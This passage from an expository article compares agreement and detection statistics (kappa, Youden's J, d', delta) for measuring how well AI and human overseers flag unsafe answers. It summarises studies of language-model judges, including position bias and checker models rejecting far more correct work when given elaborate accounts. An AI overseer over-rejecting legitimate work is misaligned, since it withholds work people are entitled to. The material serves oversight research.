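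When two weak raters are compared, ν is the product of the shares of items they each know, if what one knows is independent of what the other knows. For two equally good raters, ν is the square of each one's share, so a coefficient of 0.49 means that each knows 70% of the items. For this reason, William Perreault and Laurence Leigh took the square root of the Brennan–Prediger coefficient in an index they published for market research in 1989. The two overseers described earlier, who were each right on 90% of binary items and agreed on 82%, have a Brennan–Prediger coefficient of 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.80, which is also what the fixed-rate correction gives for an accuracy of 90%.

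A team will underrate its annotators if it forgets to take the square root of the kappa between them. Suppose an overseer has a kappa of 0.60 against an expert reference, and two crowd workers have a kappa of 0.49 with each other. The team may conclude that the overseer knows more than the workers, although each worker may know 70% of the answers.

But taking the square root can overstate how much raters know. Some items are textbook cases that any competent rater recognises, while others are too hard for everybody. If two raters know exactly the same items, the probability that both know an item equals the share that each knows, so a coefficient of 0.49 would mean that each knows 49%. Albert Maxwell's 1977 model assumed this complete overlap. Overseers with similar training probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. A coefficient of 0.49 therefore suggests that each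 knows between 49% and 70% of the items, but it cannot show where in that range they are.

### Delta and the limits of two labels

In 2004, the statisticians Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo used the guessing model to develop a different coefficient, delta, which began as a model of multiple-choice tests. According to a proposal from the University of Granada, a student in this model recognises a share Δ of the items and otherwise picks option j with probability π_j, which may differ between options. When option i is correct, the student chooses option j with probability (1 − Δ)π_j, plus Δ if i and j are the same. The proposal traces Δ as a measure of knowledge to Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on mental test scores.

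To extend it to raters, Martín Andrés and Femia Marzo gave each category its own share of recognised items and estimated the guessing distribution from the disagreements. This drops the assumptions that guesses are uniform and that skill is the same for every true label. A category's estimated share can be negative, which they interpret as recognising the items "the wrong way round".

With two raters and two labels, however, the model has four unknown quantities but only three independent proportions from which to estimate them, as Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández (2026) explain in *Estimators of different delta coefficients*. The workaround is to create an empty third category, add 0.5 to all nine cells of the enlarged table, fit the model and rescale the result to the two real categories. This gives a delta of about 0.57 for the running example and about 0.73 for the "always safe" rule.

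The counts show how much the workaround has to determine. Let g be the share of the overseer's guesses that are flags, and assume each count equals its expected value.

- If g is 0.20, the overseer knew 25 of the 40 unsafe answers and flagged 3 of the other 15. It knew none of the 160 safe answers and flagged 32 of them. It knew 25 of the 200 answers, or 12.5%.
- If g is 0.50, it knew 16 of the unsafe answers and 96 of the safe ones, or 56% of all the answers, as the Brennan–Prediger coefficient implies.
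- If g is about 0.62, it knew roughly 8 of the unsafe answers and 108 of the safe ones, or 58%.

All three overseers would produce the same table, and 58% is the highest share of known answers that any value of g allows. The overseer may therefore have known anywhere from an eighth of the answers to 58% of them, unless there is reason to think it knew safe and unsafe answers equally often. Delta is close to the maximum. The AC1 of 0.65 is outside the range, so it is not a valid estimate of the share of known answers. More generally, Moss points out that AC1 is not a knowledge coefficient, even though Gwet justified it with a guessing model.

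Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández defend delta with a table in which two raters classify 100 subjects. The raters agree on the first category for 80 subjects, never agree on the second, and disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. Kappa is −0.11 and delta is 0.58, or 0.71 after a correction for small samples. They find the low kappa very surprising because the raters agreed 80% of the time. It seems less surprising as a measure of what the raters might have known. Each used the first category for 90 subjects, so unrelated labels would have agreed for about 82 subjects (81 in the first category and 1 in the second), slightly more than the 80 observed. According to the Granada proposal itself, delta is unreliable in two-by-two tables when both raters strongly favour the same label and the value is close to what independent labels would give. In that case, the proposal recommends assuming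 that the labels are independent and that there is no agreement beyond chance.

Delta is more useful with three or more labels, because the data can then separate knowledge from guessing habits. A safety team could have its overseers use graded labels, such as "safe", "minor risk" and "serious risk". But delta assumes that a wrong label is a guess, however many labels there are.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

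Real guesses are neither exactly uniform nor exactly proportional to the true label frequencies, so Moss ran simulations to compare how much error this causes in each coefficient. Each simulated study had between 2 and 20 raters and between 2 and 10 categories. The raters' skills came from a distribution with a mean of 0.82, so a typical rater knew about four items in five. Moss varied how far the true label frequencies and the guessing distributions departed from what each coefficient requires, and measured the average distance between the coefficient and the true ν.

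In one set of simulations, the true frequencies and the guesses both varied around a uniform distribution. Kappa's average error stayed below 0.005 when the true frequencies were nearly even, but reached 0.07 when they were very uneven. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient's error never exceeded 0.008. In another set, the baseline was an uneven distribution shared by the guesses and the true labels, which should have favoured kappa. When nothing strayed from that baseline, kappa was exactly right, and Brennan–Prediger was off by only 0.011. When the true frequencies moved far from the guesses, kappa's error rose to about a third, while Brennan–Prediger's largest error was 0.034. Letting the raters' skills correlate changed the results little.

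Moss also checked the 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the real ν in 95% of simulated studies. With 100 items and very uneven true frequencies, kappa's intervals contained it about 51% of the time in the first set of simulations and between 9% and 12% in the second. Larger samples lowered these rates further because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The lowest rates for Brennan–Prediger were 90% in the first set and 58% in the second. But when the true frequencies matched the average guess and individual raters' habits varied widely, Brennan–Prediger's intervals contained ν only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for kappa's.

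A little algebra shows why Brennan–Prediger held up so well. If guesses match the other rater's labels at the rate a, and the coefficient assumes 1/m, its error is

(1 − ν) × (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The factor 1 − ν is small when raters know most of the items. The difference a − 1/m is small when guesses are roughly uniform, however uneven the true labels are, because a uniform guess is equally likely to match any label. But kappa's chance term depends on the raters' overall label use, which for skilled raters mostly reflects the true frequencies. When most items belong to one category, the formula therefore corrects for chance as if raters would guess that category, even if they would not.

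Both protections weaken for weak overseers. The overseer who knew half the answers and flagged 40% of the rest gets a coefficient of 0.56, which is too high by 0.06. An overseer with the same guessing habit who knew only a tenth of the answers, like the crowd workers of Recchia and colleagues on their two-option questions, would get about 0.21, more than double the true share. Moss's simulated raters knew far more than that. In the second set of simulations they tended to guess the more common labels, but they guessed on only about one item in five, which kept the coefficient's average error small. The simulations are therefore rather weak evidence about the overseers who most need a correction, though they are good evidence about competent annotators.

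Moss recommends reporting kappa, or its version for several raters, together with the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, to cover both guesses that follow the true frequencies and guesses that are uniform. He calls his conclusions tentative and his simulations limited in scope. The two coefficients are often close. When Moss reanalysed a study in which four judges sorted 50 breast cancer biopsy samples into five categories, kappa was 0.57 and Brennan–Prediger was 0.60. In the running example they are further apart, at 0.42 and 0.56, and the estimate that allows for any guessing habit falls between them, at 0.50. The true share need not lie between the two coefficients, but a wide gap suggests that the answer depends on how the overseer guesses.

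### Kappa for model judges

The largest recent study to argue for kappa in AI evaluation is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). They tested 21 language models as judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. In MT-Bench, judges compare two answers to an open-ended prompt, for which human experts have already chosen the answer they prefer or called a tie. In JudgeBench, judges decide which of two answers is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs an answer that people chose with one they rejected.

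The main result is that exact match, the share of items on which a judge's verdict equals the human label, was between 34 and 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that uncorrected agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

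The formula for kappa allows a check. If exact match (EM) and kappa come from the same items, subtracting one from the other gives

EM − kappa = pe × (1 − EM) / (1 − pe).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement (pe) is 0.5 and the gap between EM and kappa is 1 − EM. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that would be 15 points, not 33.8. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, reasoning that its three labels are balanced, which would make the gap 7.5 points. A gap of 33.8 points would require chance agreement of 0.69, which is too high for balanced labels. Two raters would reach that level if they both used one label for 81% of the items.

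The averages over all 21 judges show that the problem is specific to MT-Bench:

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Gap expected at pe = 0.5 | Average gap that Norman and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 17 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 21 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 9 points | 10.2 points |

Ties are the likely cause. Norman and colleagues say that their exact match excludes items the human experts called a tie. They mention no such exclusion for kappa, and they describe MT-Bench as having three labels. If kappa covers all the items, the two numbers come from different sets of items. With chance agreement at one third, the paper's figure, a kappa of 0.511 would then mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 67% of all items, compared with 85% of those without a tie. A judge that almost never declared a tie would produce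 that difference if about a fifth of the human labels were ties. About half of the 34-point gap between exact match and kappa would then come from the judge's failure to recognise ties, and the other half from the correction for chance.

The paper's explanation for the pattern is also wrong, because balanced labels lower chance agreement. The paper claims they raise it, and attributes the large gap on MT-Bench to this effect. As Artstein and Poesio point out, chance agreement under Scott's definition is lowest when raters use all the categories equally. For two raters with the same label frequencies, it is 0.33 with three equally common labels, 0.50 with two, and 0.68 when one of two labels covers 80% of the items.

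The advice to correct for chance still holds, and the correction changes scores considerably on the two-label benchmarks. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o has an exact match (EM) of 0.667 but a kappa of 0.309. When the labels are balanced, though, kappa is close to 2 × EM − 1, so a team could get nearly the same number from the fixed-rate correction.

RewardBench also shows how much kappa can depend on the layout of a test. Its standard procedure for evaluating judges that write out their verdicts always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A". A judge's rate of saying "A" is then both its exact match and its chance agreement, which makes kappa zero for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, the kappas rose to between 0.616 and 0.898. Similarly, an overseer tested only on unsafe answers would have a kappa of zero even if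 it caught 39 out of 40.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can agree with itself almost perfectly and still have a strong position bias, meaning that its choice depends on the order of the answers. This matters for anyone who uses agreement as evidence of knowledge. They had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts on the same items and measured each one's self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992 on MT-Bench. To measure position bias, they showed every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would have favoured each position half the time, but Qwen's rate was 19 points away from that. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

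The guessing model explains how this can happen. Its chance-corrected coefficients separate knowledge from luck only if the raters guess independently, so that their guesses sometimes disagree. A model that always picks the first answer when it is unsure will make the same guess on every run, and the coefficients will count those repeated guesses as knowledge. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this habit, but that test is impossible when there is only one answer to label "safe" or "unsafe".

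## The case for separating discrimination from readiness to flag

An overseer's accuracy depends both on how well it can tell unsafe answers from safe ones and on how readily it says "unsafe". Kappa and the fixed-rate correction each give one number, so a change in readiness can look like a change in the ability to tell answers apart. Psychologists had the same problem when they asked people whether they had seen a faint light or whether a word had been on an earlier list. Some people said yes more readily than others without seeing or remembering any better, so psychologists measured readiness and discrimination separately.

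### Guessing at any rate

The simplest way to separate them keeps the knowledge-or-guess model but lets the overseer guess unevenly. Suppose the overseer knows a share s of the unsafe answers and the same share of the safe ones, and flags a share g of the answers it doesn't know. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

H = s + (1 − s)g

F = (1 − s)g.

Guessing adds the same amount to both rates, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

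H − F = s.

This difference is Youden's J, proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. In the running example, J is 0.50 and g is F/(1 − J) = 0.40, as Moss's formula for a trusted reference also implied. If the overseer works this way, the fixed-rate correction (0.56) overstates its discrimination and kappa (0.42) understates it.

The next table compares three overseers who each know half of the 200 answers and differ only in how often they flag the rest.

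| Share of unknown answers flagged (g) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Fixed-rate correction | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Accuracy ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 even though all three know the same amount. On these items, the fixed-rate correction is right only when g is 0.50, and kappa is right only when g equals the prevalence, 0.20. J is right for every g. It also doesn't depend on prevalence, because each of the rates it uses is calculated from only one class of answers.

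The counts themselves are a weak argument for J over its rivals. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/160) = 0.079,

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65 and includes both 0.56 and 0.42. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 unsafe answers. The case for J is that it assumes less about guessing.

It still assumes that the overseer knows equal shares of both classes, which may be false. To be certain that advice on drug doses is dangerous, an overseer needs to spot one wrong dose, but to be certain that it is safe, the overseer would have to check every dose. Suppose, then, that only unsafe answers can be known for certain, and let u be the share of them that the overseer knows. It guesses on all the safe answers, so F = g and H = u + (1 − u)F. Solving for u gives

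u = (H − F)/(1 − F) = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625.

This is the overseer from the previous section who knew 25 of the 40 unsafe answers and none of the safe ones. 0.625 is higher than J but reflects less knowledge overall, because it applies only to the unsafe answers.

### Evidence in degrees

Both formulas assume that the overseer either knows whether an answer is safe or has no idea. Signal detection theory, in its basic version, instead assumes that every answer gives the overseer some impression of danger, strong or weak, and that the overseer flags the answer if the impression exceeds a cut-off. Unsafe answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from safe and unsafe answers overlap, so any cut-off misses some unsafe answers or flags some safe ones. The theory usually assumes that the strength of the impressions is normally distributed within each group, with the same spread.

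The two error rates then show where the cut-off lies. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of cases falls, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.20) = −0.84. The overseer flagged 20% of the safe answers, which puts the cut-off 0.84 standard deviations above the average safe answer. It flagged 70% of the unsafe ones, which puts the cut-off 0.52 below the average unsafe answer. The averages are therefore 0.52 + 0.84 standard deviations apart. This distance is the sensitivity, d':

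d' = z(H) − z(F) = 1.37.

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)) = 0.16.

A positive criterion means the overseer flags only when the evidence is somewhat above the midpoint. With these sample sizes, though, the 95% interval for c runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the overseer may have no bias against flagging. The interval for d' is 0.90 to 1.83.

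If the overseer lowers its cut-off for flagging, it catches more dangers and raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Better discrimination raises the whole curve, while changing the cut-off only moves the overseer along it.

The informed overseer scored below the rule that labels everything "safe" because it flagged answers too readily to maximise accuracy. With d' fixed at 1.37, a stricter cut-off would have flagged about 4% of the safe answers and 37% of the unsafe ones. This would have raised its accuracy by six points to 0.84, above the rule's 0.80, but it would also have missed more dangers. The overseer's actual cut-off minimises expected loss if a missed danger is about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm, so its lower accuracy may reflect a reasonable policy.

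The drawback of this approach is that it no longer estimates the share of items the overseer knows. Signal detection theory assumes the overseer never knows outright whether an answer is safe, and d' measures how much its impressions of safe and unsafe answers overlap. If an overseer with a d' of 1.37 saw a safe and an unsafe answer side by side and had to pick the unsafe one, it would choose correctly about 83% of the time.

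### Where the two accounts conflict

J and d' rank overseers' knowledge in the same order when the overseers are equally willing to flag, but can rank them differently when willingness varies. An overseer with a d' of 1.37 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) flags 75% of unsafe answers and 25% of safe ones, so its J is 0.51. If a manager then tells it to keep false alarms to 5% and its d' stays the same, its hit rate falls to 39% and its J to 0.34. The overseer has only become more cautious, but a team that relied on J would conclude that it had lost a third of its knowledge.

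The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the overseer knows half the answers and guesses on the rest. Cutting its false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would leave J at 0.50 but raise d' from 1.37 to 1.77. A team that relied on d' would wrongly conclude that the overseer's discrimination had improved.

More data would make either mistake more convincing. With 200 answers judged at each criterion, the false drop in J from 0.51 to 0.34 is about 1.5 standard errors, which a careful team would ignore. With 2,000 answers at each criterion, the same drop is nearly 5 standard errors.

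The choice therefore depends on what happens when an overseer changes its cut-off. All three accounts fit the running example exactly, because each has two adjustable quantities and the data supply two rates. They make different predictions for other false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if half of each class is known | Hit rate if only unsafe answers can be known | Hit rate under signal detection theory |
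|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A team could test these predictions by asking the overseer to label a similar set under stricter instructions. If false alarms fell to 5%, the first account would predict 22 hits out of 40, the second about 26 and signal detection theory about 16. Forty unsafe answers would be too few to decide firmly between the three, since the hit rate would have a standard error of about 0.08, but a few hundred would be enough.

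### The curves behind common scores

The psychologist John Swets argued in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (1986) that every score for yes-or-no judgements assumes a model of how the judgements are made. For each common score, he plotted a curve through all the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates that give the same value. Anyone who uses the score implicitly expects an overseer's rates to move along that curve when only its readiness to flag changes.

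On a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate, points with the same J lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The one-sided formula also gives a straight line, which ends in the corner where the overseer flags everything. Plain accuracy gives a straight line whose slope depends on the prevalence of unsafe answers. If 20% of answers are unsafe, the hit rate must rise by four points to offset each extra point of false alarms. Kappa gives straight lines too, and it equals J when the classes are the same size. All these scores therefore imply a threshold model, in which the overseer recognises some answers with certainty and cannot tell the others apart.

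Swets graded the scores by how well the lines they predict match the curves found in experiments. The threshold scores got a D. The measure d' and three closely related measures got a C, because they allow the criterion to move but assume that the two distributions have the same spread. A few scores that also allow the spreads to differ got a B, the highest grade he gave.

A companion paper, *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986), gives the evidence for these grades, with curves from experimental psychology, medical imaging, weather forecasting, lie detection and other fields. If impressions are normally distributed, the curve is a straight line when both axes use z-scores instead of proportions. Under a threshold model, it would bend on those axes. The observed curves were close to straight, whether the task was spotting a flash of light, remembering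 words or smells, or finding lesions on brain scans. Swets knew of no published curve with a different form.

Reading the brain scans resembles oversight most closely, because a radiologist, like an overseer, looks at a case and judges whether something is wrong with it. Twelve radiologists interpreted scans of 136 patients, 84 of whom had an abnormality that tissue examination later confirmed.

Defenders of threshold models can raise two doubts. First, most of the curves come from confidence ratings rather than from people who changed their cut-off. Second, many curves pool several people's answers, which could smooth out the sharp corners a threshold leaves in one person's data. However, Swets reports that straight lines also fitted the individual radiologists, and the same was true of four observers in a vision experiment, which weakens the second doubt.

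A more serious gap is that none of these people judged whether a text was dangerous. An overseer may recall that two drugs are lethal together but have only a vague unease about other advice. Memory researchers have a model for this mix, in which people recollect some items with certainty and judge the others by a graded sense of familiarity. That model also fits the running example, because the overseer could have recognised 30% of the unsafe answers with certainty and judged everything else with a d' of 1.02.

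### Wrong conclusions from the wrong score

Research on police line-ups shows how much harm a mismatched score can cause. A witness may see all the photographs at once or one at a time. For years researchers compared the two methods by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. In 2011, Steblay, Dysart and Wells pooled 72 tests and found ratios of 7.72 when photographs were shown one at a time and 5.78 when they were shown together. By 2013, about a third of US police forces were using the one-at-a-time method.

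The ratio of hits to false alarms rises when witnesses become more reluctant to choose, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. When researchers plotted full ROC curves for the two kinds of line-up, they found no advantage in showing the photographs one at a time, and some evidence that showing them together was better. Witnesses who saw one photograph at a time had mostly become less willing to pick anybody. The same effect can occur in the running example, where the hit rate is 3.5 times the false-alarm rate. If the overseer kept its d' and cut its false-alarm rate to 5%, the ratio would more than double, to 7.8.

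A similar error, this time from relying on J, affected research on reasoning. People tend to accept an argument as valid if they believe its conclusion. The gap between how often they accepted valid and invalid arguments was wider when the conclusions were unbelievable, and for about thirty years psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. But the curves from such experiments are bent, as signal detection theory predicts, and a single curve could account for both kinds of conclusion. People seem to have been equally good at spotting valid arguments in both cases, but readier to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion.

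Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, tested how often measures of memory ability report a difference between groups that have the same ability. They simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two groups differed only in their willingness to say "old", meaning that they had seen an item before. A sound measure should report a difference in ability in about 5% of these experiments. The data came from four models: a threshold model, signal detection with equal spread, signal detection with unequal spread, and a mixture of recollection and familiarity. J and d' both produced too many false differences when the data came from a model other than the one each measure assumes.

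The measure that did well was d_a, which extends d' to distributions with different spreads. It divides the distance between the two averages by the square root of the average of the two variances. Levi and colleagues reviewed 253 recent articles on recognition memory and found that plain accuracy and J accounted for nearly a quarter of the measures in use, so researchers still use the measures the warning concerns.

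### The equal-spread assumption

The result is also a reason against using d' for a team with only one pair of rates. On z axes, equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1, but most slopes Swets collected lie between 0.5 and 1.5. In the vision experiment, the slopes were between 0.71 and 0.89, so impressions varied more when the light was present.

Something similar is likely in safety work, because unsafe answers range from blatant instructions for harm to subtle errors. Suppose the standard deviation of the overseer's impressions is 25% larger for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The slope is then 0.8. If the overseer kept the same ability and changed only its cut-off, d' would fall from 1.53 at a false-alarm rate of 5% to 1.37 at 20% and 1.20 at 50%. This error is smaller than J's when signal detection theory holds, but a team comparing a strict overseer with a lenient one could still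 mistake it for a difference in knowledge.

Estimating the slope takes at least two points on the curve, so nobody can calculate d_a from the running example without assuming a slope. When researchers can't get more points, Swets preferred d' or a related measure to the threshold scores. This is sensible if safety judgements resemble the tasks he surveyed. A team that wants to estimate the share of items the overseer knows must use a threshold model anyway, and should say which one.

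### When an explanation makes a model suspicious

Researchers now use signal detection theory to study AI overseers themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model checking another model's work becomes gullible when the work comes with a detailed account of how careful the first model had been. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant to meet several criteria. The recommendation either met all the criteria or failed exactly one, and the models doing the checking could always see the customer review that exposed the fault.

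The researchers varied the account from nothing to eight steps with a claim to have double-checked the broken criterion, and they varied whether each review included the restaurant's name. Every model judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable judgements.

The models rejected at least 99.3% of faulty recommendations at every level of detail. In 98.1% of those rejections they named the criterion that was broken, so they were not catching errors by rejecting everything. But they also rejected more correct work. When reviews carried no names, the false rejection rate of the worst-affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 58% without an account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two other open-weight models rose from 37% to 58% and from 53% to 75%. Those for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

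Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and J from 0.60 to 0.40. But d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while the criterion, which here measures how much evidence of a fault a model needs before it rejects, fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were as able as before but more suspicious. If so, a clearer standard for rejection might fix the problem, but a more capable overseer would not.

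The change in false rejections is convincing, but the values of d' and c are less informative than they seem. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so the researchers used a standard adjustment that adds half a case to the hits and one to the total. With about 285 faulty recommendations at each level, perfect detection then gives a z of 2.92. With ten times as many, all caught, z would be 3.57 and d' would rise to about 3.3. The adjustment also affects the criterion, c. Roughly three fifths of the shift in c comes from the models going from about four missed faults to none, and the rest comes from the extra false rejections.

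A more suspicious overseer should reject more sound work and more faulty work, but these models were already rejecting nearly all the faulty work, so the prediction could be tested only on sound work. Using faults that are harder to find would leave room for the hit rate to rise.

Some of the false rejections also seem to come from missing information. Without names on the reviews, about 60% of the models' stated reasons for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names removed this complaint and cut Qwen's false rejections from 96% to 65% under the most elaborate account. Chen and colleagues count the improvement as a change of criterion, but it fits better as a gain in discrimination, since the models received useful information and made fewer false rejections while still catching nearly all the faults. The stronger evidence of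 suspicion is that even with the names, Qwen's false rejections rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew, although the account contained only the assistant's own claims.

### When advice changes a person's standard

People's standards can shift in the same way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and two of these also received either an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

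Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, with c lower by 0.19, 0.21 or 0.34 depending on the design. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

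If the task had been to identify suspects, a lower criterion would have meant more false accusations at the same overall accuracy. The finding that ability stayed the same is less certain, because each person judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test. Individual hit and false-alarm rates were therefore very rough, and the study could have missed a modest difference in d'. The people with more knowledge were still members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about professional experts.

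### Does the theory describe language models?

If willingness and discrimination are separate, something that affects only willingness should change c but not d'. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open-weight language models, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts. The prompt stated what share of the texts was by an AI, and Laubrock changed the stated share from 20% to 80% while keeping the texts the same.

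The criterion (c) moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated, so the criterion could not move. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average, while discrimination (d') changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The change in d' was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d' only three times.

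The separation therefore holds approximately for these models. But the test is not evidence for bell curves over thresholds, because Laubrock calculated d' from how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other on each text, rather than from a single pair of rates. If the stated share makes "AI" more attractive by the same amount for every text, the order of the texts does not change, and neither does d', whatever the shape of the distributions.

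Some of the models had a d' well below zero. Qwen3 8B, after its assistant training, scored −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it tended to find the human articles more AI-like than the AI ones. Willingness to say "AI" cannot produce this, because it shifts the preference for all texts equally. Qwen3 8B must have responded to real differences between the texts and taken them as signs of the wrong author. Under a knowledge-or-guess model, the same result would imply a negative share of known items.

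The single-word answers hid most of this. In 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. When labels hardly vary, J and the single-pair d' can measure almost nothing, even if the underlying preferences rank the texts clearly.

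## The case for reporting error rates by class without a correction

A team deciding whether to rely on an overseer needs to know how many dangers it will miss and how many harmless answers it will send for review. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate show this directly, without any theory of how people guess. Some researchers therefore want to report error rates without correcting for chance. They have made this argument mostly against kappa, in fields that have used it for decades.

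### One coefficient, many overseers

Kappa for the running example is 0.42. Two very different overseers would get the same score on the same 200 answers:

| Overseer | Dangers missed (of 40) | False alarms (of 160) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 27 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Running example | 12 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Quick to flag | 0 | 57 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

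A hospital would hardly treat these three as interchangeable, since one misses two thirds of the dangers and another misses none. Nobody can work out the error rates from a kappa of 0.42 alone. But anyone who has the two error rates, the prevalence and the number of answers can rebuild the table of counts and calculate a coefficient from it.

The geographers Pontius and Millones reached a similar view from work on maps in *Death to Kappa* (2011). A land-cover map gives each cell a category, such as forest or farmland, and researchers check it against a reference map much as a team checks an overseer against reference labels. After more than a decade of working with kappa and its variants, Pontius and Millones found them useless, misleading or flawed in the practical applications they had seen, and urged their profession to abandon them. One of their complaints is that kappa uses randomness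 as its baseline, which is of little use to people choosing between real maps.

They divide the total disagreement into two parts instead of using kappa. Quantity disagreement comes from using a category too often or too rarely, and allocation disagreement comes from putting it in the wrong places. Pontius (2000) had earlier called these quantification error and location error. In the running example, the total disagreement is 44/200 = 0.22. The overseer raised 60 flags when 40 answers were unsafe, so the quantity disagreement is 20/200 = 0.10. The other 0.12 is allocation disagreement, made up of 12 missed dangers and 12 false alarms that the overseer could correct by moving 12 flags.

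This division helps a map-maker see what to repair, but it is less suited to safety work because it treats missed dangers and false alarms alike. An overseer with 32 missed dangers and 12 false alarms would also score 0.10 and 0.12, although it would miss 80% of the dangers instead of 30%. The rule that labels everything "safe" has an allocation disagreement of zero. Hit and false-alarm rates avoid both problems, so they are a better argument for not correcting for chance.

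### How prevalence changes kappa

The main evidence against kappa is that it changes when the overseer does not. Suppose the overseer keeps its hit rate of 0.70 and its false-alarm rate of 0.20 while the share of unsafe answers varies:

| Unsafe answers | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
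| 2% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Kappa falls by four fifths from the first row to the last, while accuracy rises slightly.

If only 2% of answers were unsafe, the same 40 unsafe answers would be among 2,000. The overseer would still catch 28 of them, but it would also flag 392 of the 1,960 safe answers. If we scattered its 420 flags at random, it would be right on about 1,557 answers. It is right on 1,596, a gain of 39. A perfect overseer would gain 443, so the corrected score is 39/443, or 0.09. In the original 200 answers, the overseer gained 32 out of a possible 76, or 0.42. The score drops because adding safe answers barely increases the gain, since there are still only 40 unsafe answers to catch, but it adds hundreds of false alarms, which widen the gap between this overseer and a perfect one.

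In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. The second is that, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels at different rates than when they use them at the same rate. The overseer in the running example makes 44 errors and flags 30% of the answers, when 20% are unsafe. An overseer that made 44 errors split evenly between false alarms and misses would flag exactly 20% but have a lower kappa, 0.31. This is reasonable when the reference is trusted, since the second overseer finds only 18 of the 40 unsafe answers. The paradox is more troubling when neither rater is the reference.

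The first paradox matters whenever a team compares results from different sets of answers. An overseer with a corrected score of 0.50 on a balanced test would score 0.09, with the same error rates, in a deployment where 2% of answers were unsafe. The team might conclude that it had become careless. Pontius and Millones also criticise researchers who forget to convert the table from their sample into an estimate for the whole population. Error rates by class make this conversion easy. Among 10,000 answers in deployment, 200 of them unsafe, the overseer should miss about 60 unsafe answers and raise about 1,960 false alarms. This assumes that the error rates stay the same in deployment, but an overseer that rarely sees an unsafe answer may become less likely to flag one.

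### Agreement on each label

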